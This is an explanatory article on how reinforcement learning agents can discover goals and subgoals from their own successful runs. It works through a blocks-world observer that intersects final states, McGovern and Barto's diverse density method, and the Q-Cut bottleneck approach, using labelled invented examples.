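# How autonomous reinforcement learning agents can discover goals from their own successful behaviour

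## Rewards, needs, goals and options: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from the consequences of its actions. In most applications, a person decides beforehand what counts as doing well and encodes it as numerical rewards. Goal discovery concerns agents that are not given such a definition. Such an agent may have a need similar to hunger, an internal condition it has to maintain, and its behaviour will occasionally satisfy that need by chance. If the agent records those occasions and groups similar ones, whatever they have in common is a candidate goal for the future. Researchers have tried versions of this idea in simulated worlds, on physical robots and with language models.

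### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that affects what happens next. For a wheeled robot, the state might include its position, camera image and battery level, and the actions might be to roll forward or turn. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run, and goal discovery methods use trajectories as their data.

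The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return, which is the sum

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the longer they take to arrive. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds only 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. The agent therefore comes to prefer short routes even if nobody has asked it to hurry. Many algorithms work by estimating values, meaning the return that the agent can expect from a given state, or from a given action in that state.

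The reward function, the rule that produces the rewards, normally comes from outside the agent, so the agent learns to reach a goal that somebody else has chosen. In a traditional problem, the agent receives a reward for each transition it experiences but has no access to the function itself, as Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Even when one agent learns to reach many goals, engineers usually fix the set of goals in advance and write a reward function for each.

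### What a designer can supply

A designer who knows about the charger for a battery-powered mobile robot can write a task reward of 1 for any transition that connects the robot to the charger and 0 for all others. The robot still has to learn how to reach the charger, but it doesn't have to discover that goal because the reward function already specifies it.

The designer could instead build in a need. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "the battery is sufficiently charged". In this scheme, a need is hardwired and independent of any domain, where a domain is an environment together with the robot's body. A drive measures how far the need is from being satisfied. *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (Fallas Hernández, Martínez Alonso and colleagues, 2025) describes goals as the target states that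 reduce drives. In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) describe the whole chain, in which the designer embeds needs, drives encode their urgency, and the robot discovers goals and learns skills by acting to regulate its drives. They use language models to turn a user's spoken wishes into additional drives, but leave the robot to discover specific goals.

A success detector provides the least information of these sources. A person or program labels each finished run a success or a failure. One label on a run of 500 steps doesn't show which steps mattered. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of methods that learn behaviour at several time scales, describes an early technique that needs only two sets of trajectories, those that reached the goal and those that did not. The technique looks for states that are typical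 of the successful set.

These supplies overlap. A fall in a drive is a number, so a designer can feed it to a learning algorithm as a reward, and a success label can become a reward of 1 on the last step. Any of them can serve as a success signal, meaning whatever marks a run as having worked. They differ in what the designer's rule refers to. A task reward refers to something in the world, such as the charger, while a need refers to a condition inside the agent. A detector can refer to either, which deserves some suspicion, because if its code checks whether the robot is on the charger, the designer has supplied the goal and the agent can at best recover it.

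Some agents have no needs like keeping a battery charged and are driven instead by intrinsic motivation, an internal signal that rewards novelty, surprise or growing competence. Baldassarre and colleagues also class these signals as needs, which they call epistemic. The difference matters for goal discovery because a charged battery keeps a robot running, whereas a novel event satisfies curiosity even if it is of no further use to the agent.

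### Why a need leaves the goal open

The need "battery full" depends only on one internal reading, the battery level. A robot with a full battery may be on the charger or in a corridor ten minutes after leaving it, so the states that satisfy the need do not identify the charger. The robot has to find the states in which the battery level starts to rise, and it can do so only through experience.

Those states also change from place to place. The robot may have to reach a wall socket in one building and a plate in the floor in another, while a robot with a solar panel could use a sunny window. Baldassarre and colleagues call this the purpose-goal grounding problem: how can a robot with a built-in or learned purpose acquire goals that serve that purpose in each new domain? The designer can write a need once, without knowing where the robot will end up, but the robot must then work out the goal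 again wherever it goes.

Here, a goal is a set of states that the agent can recognise and tries to reach. It has to be a set because the exact same state is unlikely to recur. The goal "on the charger", for example, covers every heading of the robot, every hour of the day and every battery level. If the robot instead stored the exact camera image from its last success, it would be unlikely to see that image again soon. Fallas Hernández and colleagues call a learned category of this kind a perceptual class, meaning a region of the state space whose members look alike or serve the same function. A subgoal is a goal that the agent pursues because it helps to reach another. The doorway between the robot and its charger is a natural subgoal, particularly if it is a bottleneck state, which most routes must pass through.

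### From a goal to an option

Knowing the goal does not provide a way of getting there. For that, the standard tool is the option, which Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced as a course of action that can last many steps. An option is a triple ⟨*I*, π, β⟩:

- *I* is the start set, the states in which the agent may begin the option.
- π is the policy that picks actions while the option runs.
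- β is the stopping rule, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

Their example is a robot docking with its battery charger. The start set contains the states in which the charger is in sight, and the policy steers the robot towards it. The stopping rule ends the option with certainty when the robot has docked or has lost sight of the charger. An option can therefore stop without having succeeded. An option also doesn't need a goal. "Turn left for three steps, then stop" is a valid option if the stopping rule is allowed to count steps.

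Going from a goal to an option is mostly mechanical. Call the goal set *G* and give each state in it a value *g*(*s*), say 1, for how desirable it is to finish there. The stopping rule follows at once: β is 1 inside *G* and 0 everywhere else. The agent then learns the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, treating arrival in *G* as the payoff. In the version that Sutton and colleagues give, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how good action *a* is in state *s* for reaching this goal, and after every step from *s* to *s*′ with reward *r* it makes one of two corrections:

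*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)], if *s*′ is outside *G*

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*g*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)], if *s*′ is in *G*

Here α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. Suppose that all ordinary rewards are zero, γ is 0.9 and moves always succeed. The value of the best action then settles at 0.9 one step from the charger, 0.81 two steps away, and so on. The robot can reach the charger by taking the action with the highest value at each step.

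The start set is the only part of an option that the goal does not determine. Klissarov and colleagues' template makes the simplest choice, which is to let the option start anywhere. A more informative choice is the set of states from which the policy actually succeeds. Sutton and colleagues suggest that this set is the most useful concept of a charger a robot could have, because the robot can test and correct it without a teacher.

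All of this starts from *G*, but Sutton and colleagues say they assume the subgoals are given and do not address where they come from.

### Three routes to one charger

An invented example shows how an agent might find *G* in its own record, and how it might go wrong. A robot needs a charged battery, and its charger is a plate in the floor of room A, but it has no information about plates. It can roll one metre forward (F) or back (B), or make a quarter turn left (L) or right (R). As it wanders, its battery charge begins to rise on three occasions. Later, in room B, it repeats the movements of its first success.

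| Run | Start | Movements | Where it ended | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room A, doorway | F F F F L F F | On the plate | Rises |
| 2 | Room A, window | F R F F F R F | On the plate | Rises |
| 3 | Room A, in front of the plate | B B | On the plate | Rises |
| 4 | Room B, doorway | F F F F L F F | Beside a bookcase | Keeps falling |

Suppose the robot groups its runs by movement. A common measure of the distance between two sequences is the number of moves that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Runs 1 and 4 are at distance 0. Run 2 is at distance 3 from run 1, and run 3, which has no move in common with either, is at distance 7 from both. Any grouping by this distance puts run 1, a success, with run 4, the failure, before it puts any two successes together. Runs 1 and 4 share a start at a doorway and a left turn after four metres, neither of which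 has anything to do with charging.

If we group the runs by effect instead, runs 1, 2 and 3 go together because the battery rose in each. Run 4 is left out, even though its movements matched those of a successful run. The three successful runs started in different places and used different moves, so the only feature they share is the plate.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner made the same choice long before there were learning robots. He defined the operant, the basic unit in his account of learned behaviour, by its outcome. In an example from the introductory psychology page *operant conditioning*, a rat that presses a bar with its paw performs the same operant as a rat that presses it with its nose. Skinner, though, had picked the bar press as the effect of interest. A robot's runs have many effects. They change the light on its camera, wear down its wheels and leave it facing one wall or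 another, and sorting the runs by each effect would group them differently. The robot's need determines that the effect to sort by is the one on the battery.

Even with the right effect, the record in the table does not settle the goal. All three successes took place in room A and the only failure in room B, so "being in room A" fits the evidence as well as "being on the plate". Being in room A is a by-product, a feature present in every success that did not itself satisfy the need. A robot that took it for the goal would drive into room A, stop anywhere and run out of charge. An unsuccessful run inside room A would expose the mistake, as would a success on a plate in another room, but more successes on the same plate would not.

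The opposite problem arises when a need can be met in more than one way. If a technician swaps the battery at a workbench, the reading rises there too, and the successful runs no longer share a location. An agent that looks only for a single feature common to all of them will find nothing, or something irrelevant that happens to be true of both places. It would have to split the runs into two groups and accept two goals.

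Grouping by movement is still useful, because a sequence that recurs in many runs may be worth storing as a skill, a behaviour that the agent can use as a unit. In room A, for example, the moves of run 1 reach the plate from the doorway. But a stored sequence doesn't include a test of whether it worked. In room B, the robot would finish the last F beside the bookcase, and without a goal to check against, it couldn't tell that it had failed.

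### Four questions for every case

Researchers have built goal-discovering agents on such different foundations that their results are hard to compare directly. Four questions put them on a common footing:

1. What did the designer supply? This covers the success signal and also less visible help, such as a ready-made list of objects or a set of working skills.
2. What did the method group: whole runs, single states or sequences of actions? And by what measure of likeness?
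3. What came out as a goal? It may be a set of states that the agent can recognise. It may also turn out to be a reward function or a skill, with no stated goal in it.
4. How did the researchers test it? A goal that fits the runs it came from has passed a weak test; one that still guides the agent after the room, the starting point or the by-products have changed has passed a much stronger one.

For the robot in room A, the designer supplied a need and four movements. The method grouped whole runs by their effect on the battery, and the resulting goal was either the plate or the room. Nobody has tested which yet, though the obvious way would be to move the plate.

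## Finding a goal in what successful runs share at the end: a blocks-world agent

The simplest way to find what successful runs have in common is to record everything that is true at the end of each one and keep only what appears every time. Botelho, Nunes, Ribeiro and Lopes built an agent that does this in *Software agents with concerns of their own*, first posted in 2015. The agent stacks blocks in a simulated world. It has a program for stacking but no needs or rewards, and the researchers asked whether it could work out the goal of the stacking from its own behaviour.

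### An executor, an observer and an adopter

The agent has three components, which share the same sensors and actuators. The executor performs the task by following a program that contains no statement of a goal. The observer records every state and every action of the executor and learns from them. The adopter uses what the observer learns to change the agent's later behaviour. Most of the work went into the observer, and the researchers built only a small part of the adopter.

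One imagined example is a factory robot with a program for welding panels onto car doors and then fitting the doors to cars. The robot only follows instructions, but an observer with records of its behaviour would conclude that it acts as if it were trying to reach a state with welded panels and fitted doors.

To find the goal, the observer needs many runs from one behavioural class, a set of runs with the same purpose. These runs may start from different layouts and use different actions. The observer describes each state as a set of propositions, simple statements that are true in that state. For example, On(A, B) means that block A sits directly on block B, and Clear(A) means that nothing sits on A.

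### Intersecting the last states

The goal-finding algorithm has four steps:

1. Intersect all the states of all the runs in the class. The propositions that survive, such as Block(A), are true all the time, and the researchers call them static.
2. Remove the static propositions from every state. The remaining ones, called fluent, are true only some of the time.
3. Take the last state of each run.
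4. Intersect these last states. The result is the goal.

If *S* is the set of static propositions and *F*ᵢ is the last state of run *i*, the goal is

*G* = (*F*₁ ∖ *S*) ∩ (*F*₂ ∖ *S*) ∩ … ∩ (*F*ₙ ∖ *S*)

where ∖ means "without" and ∩ keeps what both sides share.

The researchers' world has three blocks, A, B and C, and a table with four spaces, P1 to P4. The robot moves one block at a time. It can only move a block with nothing on top, and only to a clear place. Its program always finishes with A on B and B on C, and the tower may stand on any space. The four invented runs below all end with On(A, B), On(B, C) and Clear(A), so the last column lists only the other fluent propositions.

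| Run | Starting layout | Moves | Also true at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B on A, A on P3, C on P1 | B to C, A to B | On(C, P1), Clear(P2), Clear(P3), Clear(P4) |
| 2 | A on C, C on P2, B on P1 | A to P3, B to C, A to B | On(C, P2), Clear(P1), Clear(P3), Clear(P4) |
| 3 | B on C, C on P3, A on P4 | A to B | On(C, P3), Clear(P1), Clear(P2), Clear(P4) |
| 4 | B on C, C on P4, A on P1 | A to B | On(C, P4), Clear(P1), Clear(P2), Clear(P3) |

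After runs 1 and 2, the intersection contains the three shared propositions plus Clear(P3) and Clear(P4). Run 3 removes Clear(P3). An agent that stopped after run 3 would treat an empty fourth space as part of its goal. Run 4 ends with the tower on that space, which removes Clear(P4).

The starting layouts matter too, because step 1 discards any fact that is true in every recorded state. Only run 1 begins with a block on top of A, so without that run the observer would discard Clear(A) as static. The same step would discard a real goal that held from start to finish. If a robot never let its battery run low, for example, the observer would discard "battery charged" along with Block(A). This is awkward for an agent with needs to maintain, and the researchers leave persistent goals, such as staying alive, to future work.

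### The test on 120 layouts

Three blocks and four spaces allow 120 layouts: 24 with every block on its own space, 72 with two blocks stacked and one alone, and 24 with all three in a tower. The researchers generated every layout, had the executor stack the blocks from each one, and saved each run in a file. The observer recovered the goal {On(A, B), On(B, C), Clear(A)} from these files. The program was written to bring about the first two propositions.

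The 120 runs provide less evidence than their number might suggest. The program fixes the order of the tower, so the runs can differ at the end only in which space the tower stands on. Step 4 therefore compares only four distinct states, and one run ending in each would have given the same intersection.

The observer used the full records to learn other things, including that B must be on C before A goes on B. The last states can't show this order because both propositions are true in them. The observer searched each run for a proposition that held before another became true, and kept the pair only if that order held in every run that contained both. Runs that started with both already true counted as consistent, but at least one run had to show the actual sequence.

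The observer also leaves out any pair in which the first proposition is a precondition of an action on the way to the second. The pair "B is on C" and "A is on B" passes this filter, because the robot can put A on B whenever both are clear. But if it does so before B is on C, B is stuck under A and can't be moved onto C.

### Why Clear(A) survives

Clear(A) is a by-product of the finished tower, because only B or C could sit on A and both are underneath it. It therefore holds at the end of every successful run, and more successes in this world would never rule it out as part of the goal. Clear(P4) was also a by-product, but the first successful run that built the tower on P4 ruled it out.

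The researchers acknowledge that Clear(A) may be a necessity rather than a goal, and suggest that the agent could run experiments to find out. There are far too many possible experiments to try them all, so the agent would first need a way to pick out suspicious propositions. Their example is a precondition of an action that achieves one of the goals. Of the three propositions, only Clear(A) fits, because the robot can't put A on B while something is on A.

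The researchers have not tested this idea. At best, it would identify conditions that might not be part of the goal, because a real goal can also be a precondition. For example, a robot meant to leave a door unlocked and open must unlock it before opening it. One could test Clear(A) by placing a fourth block, D, on the finished tower. If the tower still serves its purpose with D on top, Clear(A) was not part of the goal.

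There is a mathematical way to see why more runs of the same kind would not help. The intersection is a form of Find-S, a standard algorithm for learning a concept from examples. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) describes a version that starts with every variable in the rule and removes those that are false in a positive example. The number of examples it draws is

*m* = ⌈(1/ε) ln(|*H*|/δ)⌉

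where ε is the error rate we are willing to accept, δ is the chance of exceeding it, and |*H*| is the number of possible rules. The blocks world has 25 fluent propositions and so 2²⁵ possible rules. An error rate of 10% with 95% confidence then requires 204 examples. But an error here means a wrong answer on a new example from the same source. In a three-block world, the rule with Clear(A) and the rule without it always give the same answer, so the guarantee can hold perfectly while the by-product stays in the rule.

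The by-product also affects what the agent learns next. *Learning Rhetorical Structure Theory-based descriptions of observed behaviour* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) continues the work, using the same 120 runs to classify actions as desired, undesired or neutral. A desired action brings about part of the goal without destroying another part or causing anything undesired. The observer finds 16 desired moves, six of which qualify only because they uncover A. The researchers add that moving C from A onto B might also count as desired, although it never occurred in the runs. That move would uncover A but cover B, and the robot would have to take C off B before it could build the tower.

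One could instead define the goal by what changed during a run. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses a single demonstration and represents the goal by the differences between its start and end states. In run 2, a rule that used only such differences would correctly leave out Clear(A), which was true throughout, but would include Clear(P1) because B happened to start there. In run 3, it would miss On(B, C) because B was already on C.

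*Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) deals with irrelevant features by having the user supply a query that specifies which features matter. For example, a task about a cube's position ignores its orientation. This works well for a robot that takes instructions, but it requires someone to know the goal already.

### When the intersection comes out empty

The researchers gave the observer 120 runs of one task, so it did not have to decide which runs belonged together. An agent with several needs would have to decide that itself. Suppose its executor sometimes stacks the blocks and sometimes spreads them out on the table, and the agent groups all the runs in one class. The only proposition that both kinds of run are sure to share at the end is Clear(A), so only that by-product would remain. An agent with a success signal could sort its runs by the need each one satisfied, but this agent has no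 such signal.

Much newer systems still rely on similar help. *GRAIL* (2026) infers which goal an observed agent is pursuing. It starts with demonstrations already sorted by goal, trains a separate policy to imitate each set, and chooses the goal whose policy best explains a new trajectory. It can cope with noisy or biased behaviour, which would make an intersection fail, but it only chooses among the goals it was given. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), a method for learning symbolic descriptions from images, each demonstration comes with its goal written out.

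The blocks-world agent also depends on every run succeeding. If the robot jams in one run while B is still on A, and the observer records this as a normal ending, the intersection becomes empty because none of the three goal propositions is true in that state. It stays empty however many good runs follow, because the algorithm never restores a proposition it has removed. Riddle (1999) says that Find-S is safe if the rule can express the true concept and the data contain no errors, but calls this a "Big If".

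Imperfect sensing causes a similar problem. If the sensors miss On(A, B) in just 1% of last states, the chance that they detect it at the end of all 120 runs is 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%. Adding runs lowers this chance, but it is also how the agent eliminates accidents like Clear(P4). A more forgiving rule could keep any proposition that is true at the end of, say, 95% of runs. Botelho and colleagues propose a statistical method of this sort for a different concept, evidence. They call both the assumption that all runs succeed and the need to observe every starting layout major drawbacks.

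The observer must also recognise when a run is over. If the recording continued until the robot had started to dismantle the tower, the last state would no longer contain On(A, B).

A tolerant threshold doesn't help when a need can be met in two ways, as with the charger and the workbench. For example, any three-block tower might satisfy a need, and the robot might build A on B on C in half of its runs and C on B on A in the other half. The first tower makes On(A, B), On(B, C) and Clear(A) true, while the second makes On(C, B), On(B, A) and Clear(C) true. These sets have nothing in common, and once towers have stood on all the spaces, no proposition is true at the end of every successful run. "Three blocks high" would be the right goal, but the agent has no sensor for height, and the algorithm can only combine propositions that the designer's sensors report.

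Any rule that joins its conditions with "and" has this limit. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Classification (Categorization)* notes, such rules are easy to learn from what all positive examples share, but they suit only concepts with a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions. *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (2022) extends Find-S to rules with several alternatives. Its algorithm generalises a rule only as long as the rule remains consistent with the negative examples, so it could keep the two towers as separate goals. However, it would need some failed runs as negative examples, and the blocks-world agent has none.

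### Describing a goal and acting on it

In a small test of the goal, the researchers gave it to a planning algorithm, along with the observer's descriptions of what each move requires and changes. The executor is not very efficient. In one run that starts with A on C, it moves A onto B, takes it off again, puts B on C and then puts A back on B. It could have replaced the first two moves with a single move of A to a free space. Using the learned information, the planner produced an optimised sequence.

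The observer's results are therefore accurate enough to plan with, at least in the world that produced them. But this trial could not have revealed that Clear(A) is only a by-product. Any plan that builds the tower also leaves A clear, so the planner would produce the same plans with or without Clear(A) in the goal. In a world with a fourth block, it might make an unnecessary move to take that block off A when the tower was already built.

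The researchers distinguish between an agent that sees itself as having a goal and one that is driven by that goal. In all 120 runs the executor followed its program, and the observer's conclusions did not influence any of the moves. The goal was a description that fitted the behaviour, much as one can describe a thermostat as if it had the goal of keeping a room within a temperature range. Whether the agent really has goals does not matter for the researchers' purpose. In their account, it becomes goal-directed only when it adopts the goal and shapes its later behaviour accordingly. The planning trial was a first step in that direction, although the researchers passed the goal to the planner themselves.

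Even then, the agent would have no reason of its own to prefer a tower to three blocks spread over the table, because a tower satisfies none of its needs. The researchers suggest that the observer should also monitor the agent's internal state. The agent might then be able to interpret its behaviour as a way of keeping that state as it should be.

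## Finding subgoals by comparing successful and failed runs: diverse density

The blocks-world agent compared only the last states of its runs, and all of those runs had succeeded. An agent can learn more if it also looks at the states it passed through and at runs that failed. If every successful run went through a certain doorway and the failed runs never did, the doorway is probably a useful subgoal. McGovern and Barto (2001) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*. Their companion paper, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals* (2001), added a simulated robot.

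Their agent has an ordinary reward function, so the designer has already chosen the final goal. The agent only has to discover useful places along the way.

### Why counting visits is not enough

The main test world is a grid of 21 by 10 squares. A wall with one doorway divides it into two rooms, and the agent starts in the left room and has to reach a goal in the right one. Counting how often the agent visits each square is the obvious way to find the doorway, but it works badly because the agent spends most of its time wandering inside the rooms, which gives the doorway a low count.

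Counting each square at most once per run helps, because every successful run must include the doorway. McGovern and Barto found that the doorway then stood out much more clearly. But the counts were still noisy, and it is not obvious how to count visits when the sensors give continuous readings and no state recurs exactly. Counting also provides no principled way to use failed runs.

### Runs as bags of states

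The researchers instead treated the task as multiple-instance learning, in which labels belong to groups of examples, called "bags", rather than to single examples. A positive bag contains at least one example of what we are looking for, and a negative bag contains none. Suppose we know which keys each employee carries and which employees can open a storeroom, but not which key opens it. Each employee's key ring is a bag, and the right key must be on the ring of everyone who can open the storeroom and on no other ring.

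Here, each run is a bag and the states in it are the examples. Successful runs are positive bags and failed runs are negative bags. The designer decides what counts as success, for example reaching the goal at all or reaching it within a certain number of steps.

Diverse density, a measure that Maron and Lozano-Pérez had devised for problems of this kind, scores each candidate state *t* by how well it fits all the bags. If *p* is the closeness of a visited state to *t*, the two kinds of run contribute these factors:

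successful run: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

failed run: (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

The score of *t* is the product of the factors from all the runs, so a single factor near 0 brings the whole score close to 0. Closeness follows a bell curve that peaks when the visited state is *t* and falls towards 0 with distance. A successful run therefore contributes a factor near 1 if it came close to *t* at least once, while a failed run does so only if it stayed away from *t* throughout.

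### The score of a doorway

A small invented grid shows how the doorway gets its score. The left room has columns a to c, the right room has columns e to g, and both have rows 1 to 3, counted from the bottom. The only opening in the wall between them is the doorway, d2. The goal is g1, in the bottom right corner. The agent has made three runs:

- Run 1 reached the goal: a3, b3, c3, c2, d2, e2, f2, g2, g1.
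- Run 2 reached the goal: a1, b1, c1, c2, d2, e2, e1, f1, g1.
- Run 3 ran out of time in the left room: b1, b2, c2, c3, b3, a3.

Let closeness be e^(−4*d*²), where *d* is the straight-line distance in squares. Closeness is 1 for the square itself, 0.018 for a square that shares a side with it, and 0.0003 for a diagonal neighbour.

| Square | Factor from run 1 (success) | Factor from run 2 (success) | Factor from run 3 (failure) | Score |
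|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1, in the left room | 0.02 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| c2, in front of the doorway | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| d2, the doorway | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| e2, just past the doorway | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| f2, in the right room | 1 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| g1, the goal | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Run 1 crossed f2, so its factor is 1. Run 2 missed f2 but crossed two of its direct neighbours and two of its diagonal ones, so its factor is 1 − 0.982² × 0.9997², or about 0.04. Ordinary squares in either room score badly because different runs take different routes across a room. Both successful runs had to use the doorway, and the failed run came no closer to it than c2, so the failed run lowers the doorway's score by only 2%.

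Both successful runs crossed square c2, so without run 3 it would tie with the doorway. Run 3 rules it out because the agent visited c2 and still failed. Square e2 scores slightly higher than the doorway because it is farther from the failed run. This does no harm, since an agent that can reach e2 can get through the doorway.

The designer has to choose the width of the bell curve. With the wider curve e^(−*d*²), run 3 would lower the doorway's score from 0.98 to 0.53, even though that run never entered the doorway.

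### From a peak to an option

The goal also scores 1.00, since every successful run ends there. A fixed starting point would score the same if only successful runs were counted. McGovern and Barto therefore exclude the states around the start and the goal from the bags. They call this a static filter, and the designer sets it for each task.

The filter makes sense for an agent that already has a goal, but it would remove the state that an agent with only a need is looking for. If such an agent labelled its runs by whether its battery had charged, the charger would be among the highest-scoring states. Failed runs would also help distinguish the charger from by-products such as being in room A, because a failed run elsewhere in the room would lower the score of every spot the agent visited, but not that of the charging plate. McGovern and Barto did not try this, since their agents were rewarded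 for reaching a known goal.

After only a few runs, the highest score may fall on a square that the agent happened to cross each time. The researchers wanted states that reach the top early and stay there, so their agent recalculates the scores after every run and keeps a running average *c* for each state. Whenever a state comes out as a peak, the agent updates its average:

*c* ← λ(*c* + 1)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9, the average is 0.9 after one peak, 1.71 after two and about 5.9 after ten, and it levels off at λ/(1 − λ), which is 9. Once the average passes a threshold, the agent creates an option for reaching that state.

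To find the start set, the agent searches its saved runs for the subgoal and collects the states from the *n* steps before each visit, along with the subgoal itself. If *n* is 2, the start set from the successful runs above would be c1, c2, c3 and the doorway. The option stops when the agent reaches the subgoal or leaves the start set. The agent learns the option's policy by experience replay, which means learning again from recorded steps. It receives a reward of −1 for each step until the option ends, which favours short routes.

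### What the doorway option was good for

McGovern and Barto repeated the large-grid experiment 30 times, letting the agent create one option each time. The option most often led to a square near the doorway. The agent typically created its option after about 20 runs and then reached the goal in considerably fewer steps than an agent with only single moves. They report that the gap between the two learning curves was more than one standard deviation.

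This experiment used no failed runs, so its result supports the search for states that successes share but doesn't test the comparison with failures.

The researchers also checked why the option helped. Creating an option involves a lot of experience replay, so the agent might simply have benefited from the extra practice. They gave one agent the same amount of replay over the whole grid but no option. It learned faster than an agent without replay but slower than the one with the option. Another agent replayed only the steps in the option's start set to improve its ordinary values, and it did almost exactly as well as the agent with the option. Within a single task, then, most of the benefit came from practising the way to the doorway, which the agent could do without treating the doorway as a goal.

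That changed when the researchers moved the goal to the upper right corner and made the agent's moves less reliable, so that they succeeded 80% of the time instead of 90%. An agent that kept its old doorway option learned the new task much faster than one that started with single moves only. Agents that instead kept their old values, either for the whole grid or for the option's start set, did drastically worse. This is expected, because the old values describe the way to the old goal, whereas the doorway is on the way to both goals.

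The robot experiment was harder because its sensor readings were continuous. The simulated robot had seven sonars, a simple camera and a gripper. It had to pick up a ball and put it down near a wall without touching any walls. In 30 repeats, the subgoals it discovered clustered around states in which the ball looked large and was in the middle of the camera's view. In these states, the robot was close to the ball and facing it, as it must be to grip the ball.

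However, the researchers had made this discovery much easier by allowing only subgoals defined by the width and position of the ball's image. The robot had to find the right values of these two variables, but it didn't have to discover that the ball mattered. Learning which features define a subgoal is a separate problem. The researchers also report no effect of this subgoal on how fast the robot learned.

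### When a failed run goes through the doorway

Kretchmar, Feil and Bansal, in *Improved Automatic Discovery of Subgoals for Options in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2003), had trouble getting the method to work when they included failed runs. An agent can easily go through the doorway and then run out of time before it finds the goal. Suppose a fourth run in the small grid goes c3, c2, d2, e2, e3, f3 and stops there. Its factor for the doorway is 0, so the doorway's score drops from 0.98 to 0, which is lower than the score of even f2, an ordinary square in the right room.

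More experience makes this worse, because no later success can raise a score of 0. If 5% of failed runs go through the doorway, the chance that none of the first 50 does is only about 8%. To address this, McGovern and Barto suggested reducing the influence of failed runs by changing the width of the bell curve, or grading runs by how successful they were. Changing the width would not help with the curve used above, because closeness is always 1 for a square the agent entered. Grading might help, since a run that got through the doorway could count as a partial success.

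Kretchmar and colleagues also found that they had to set several parameters precisely, including the number of runs, their length and the point at which recording began. Small changes made the method fail, and even with good settings it worked only sporadically. Without the filter, the method ranked the squares around the goal highest, followed by those near the start and then the doorway.

They also objected to measuring closeness by physical distance. In the small grid, c1 and e1 are two squares apart on the map, but the wall makes them four moves apart. Many tasks have no physical distances.

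Their alternative ignores failed runs. It multiplies the share of successful runs that contain a state by a measure of how far the state is from both ends of a run. The distance measure starts from

2 × (steps to the nearer end) / (length of the run)

and takes the smallest value over all the runs that contain the state. A bell-shaped function then reduces low values further. In runs 1 and 2 above, the doorway is four moves from the start and four from the goal, so it has the maximum value of 1, while c2 and e2 have 0.75. In a test with two rooms and a doorway two squares long, the method picked one of the doorway squares.

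The doorway in that test was roughly halfway along the agent's route, where this measure is highest. If the agent in the small grid also made a successful run starting at c2, the doorway would be one move from the start of a five-move run. Its value would fall to 0.4, and e2 would become the best candidate. So the method replaces the hand-made filter with an assumption that good subgoals are near the middle of a run.

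Neither method works well when there are several equally good routes. UT Austin's course slides *Automatically Learning Useful Subgoals/Options* list this as a drawback of diverse density. If the wall has two doorways far apart and the agent uses each in half of its successful runs, every run through one doorway contributes a factor near 0 to the other's score, so both scores end up near 0. The blocks-world agent had the same problem with its two kinds of tower.

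The agent also can't begin finding subgoals until it has reached the goal several times using only single moves, because it needs successful runs to compare. The method therefore can't help with the hardest part of a difficult task, which is succeeding for the first time.

### Finding doorways without using success

A doorway is a bottleneck because of the layout of the rooms, whatever the agent's task. Several researchers therefore studied the map of transitions instead of sorting runs by success. In this map, each state is a point, and a line joins two states if the agent has moved directly from one to the other. The two rooms appear as dense clusters of points with very few lines between them.

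*Q-Cut* (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) finds the bottleneck by computing a minimum cut. It treats the map as a network of pipes and looks for the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity whose removal would separate a source from a target. The capacity of the pipe from state *i* to state *j* is the share of the agent's visits to *i* that were followed by a move to *j*. This prevents the states where the agent spent most of its time from dominating the result.

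The cheapest cut is not always useful, since it may separate only a corner from the rest of the room. The researchers therefore accept a cut only if its quality is high enough:

quality = (states on one side × states on the other) / (lines between them)

In the small grid, a cut between c2 and the doorway breaks one line and leaves 9 squares on one side and 10 on the other, so its quality is 90. Cutting off the corner square a3 breaks two lines and separates it from the other 18 squares, which gives a quality of 9.

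On a two-room grid like McGovern and Barto's, an agent using the minimum cut improved noticeably within two or three runs. Menache and colleagues put the figure for diverse density at about 25, though the comparison isn't exact because the two groups used different learning rates. Diverse density takes longer because it needs a collection of finished runs, while one long run through both rooms may be enough to draw the map that the minimum cut uses. The minimum cut also handles two doorways, because separating the rooms means cutting both, even if the agent nearly always uses the same one.

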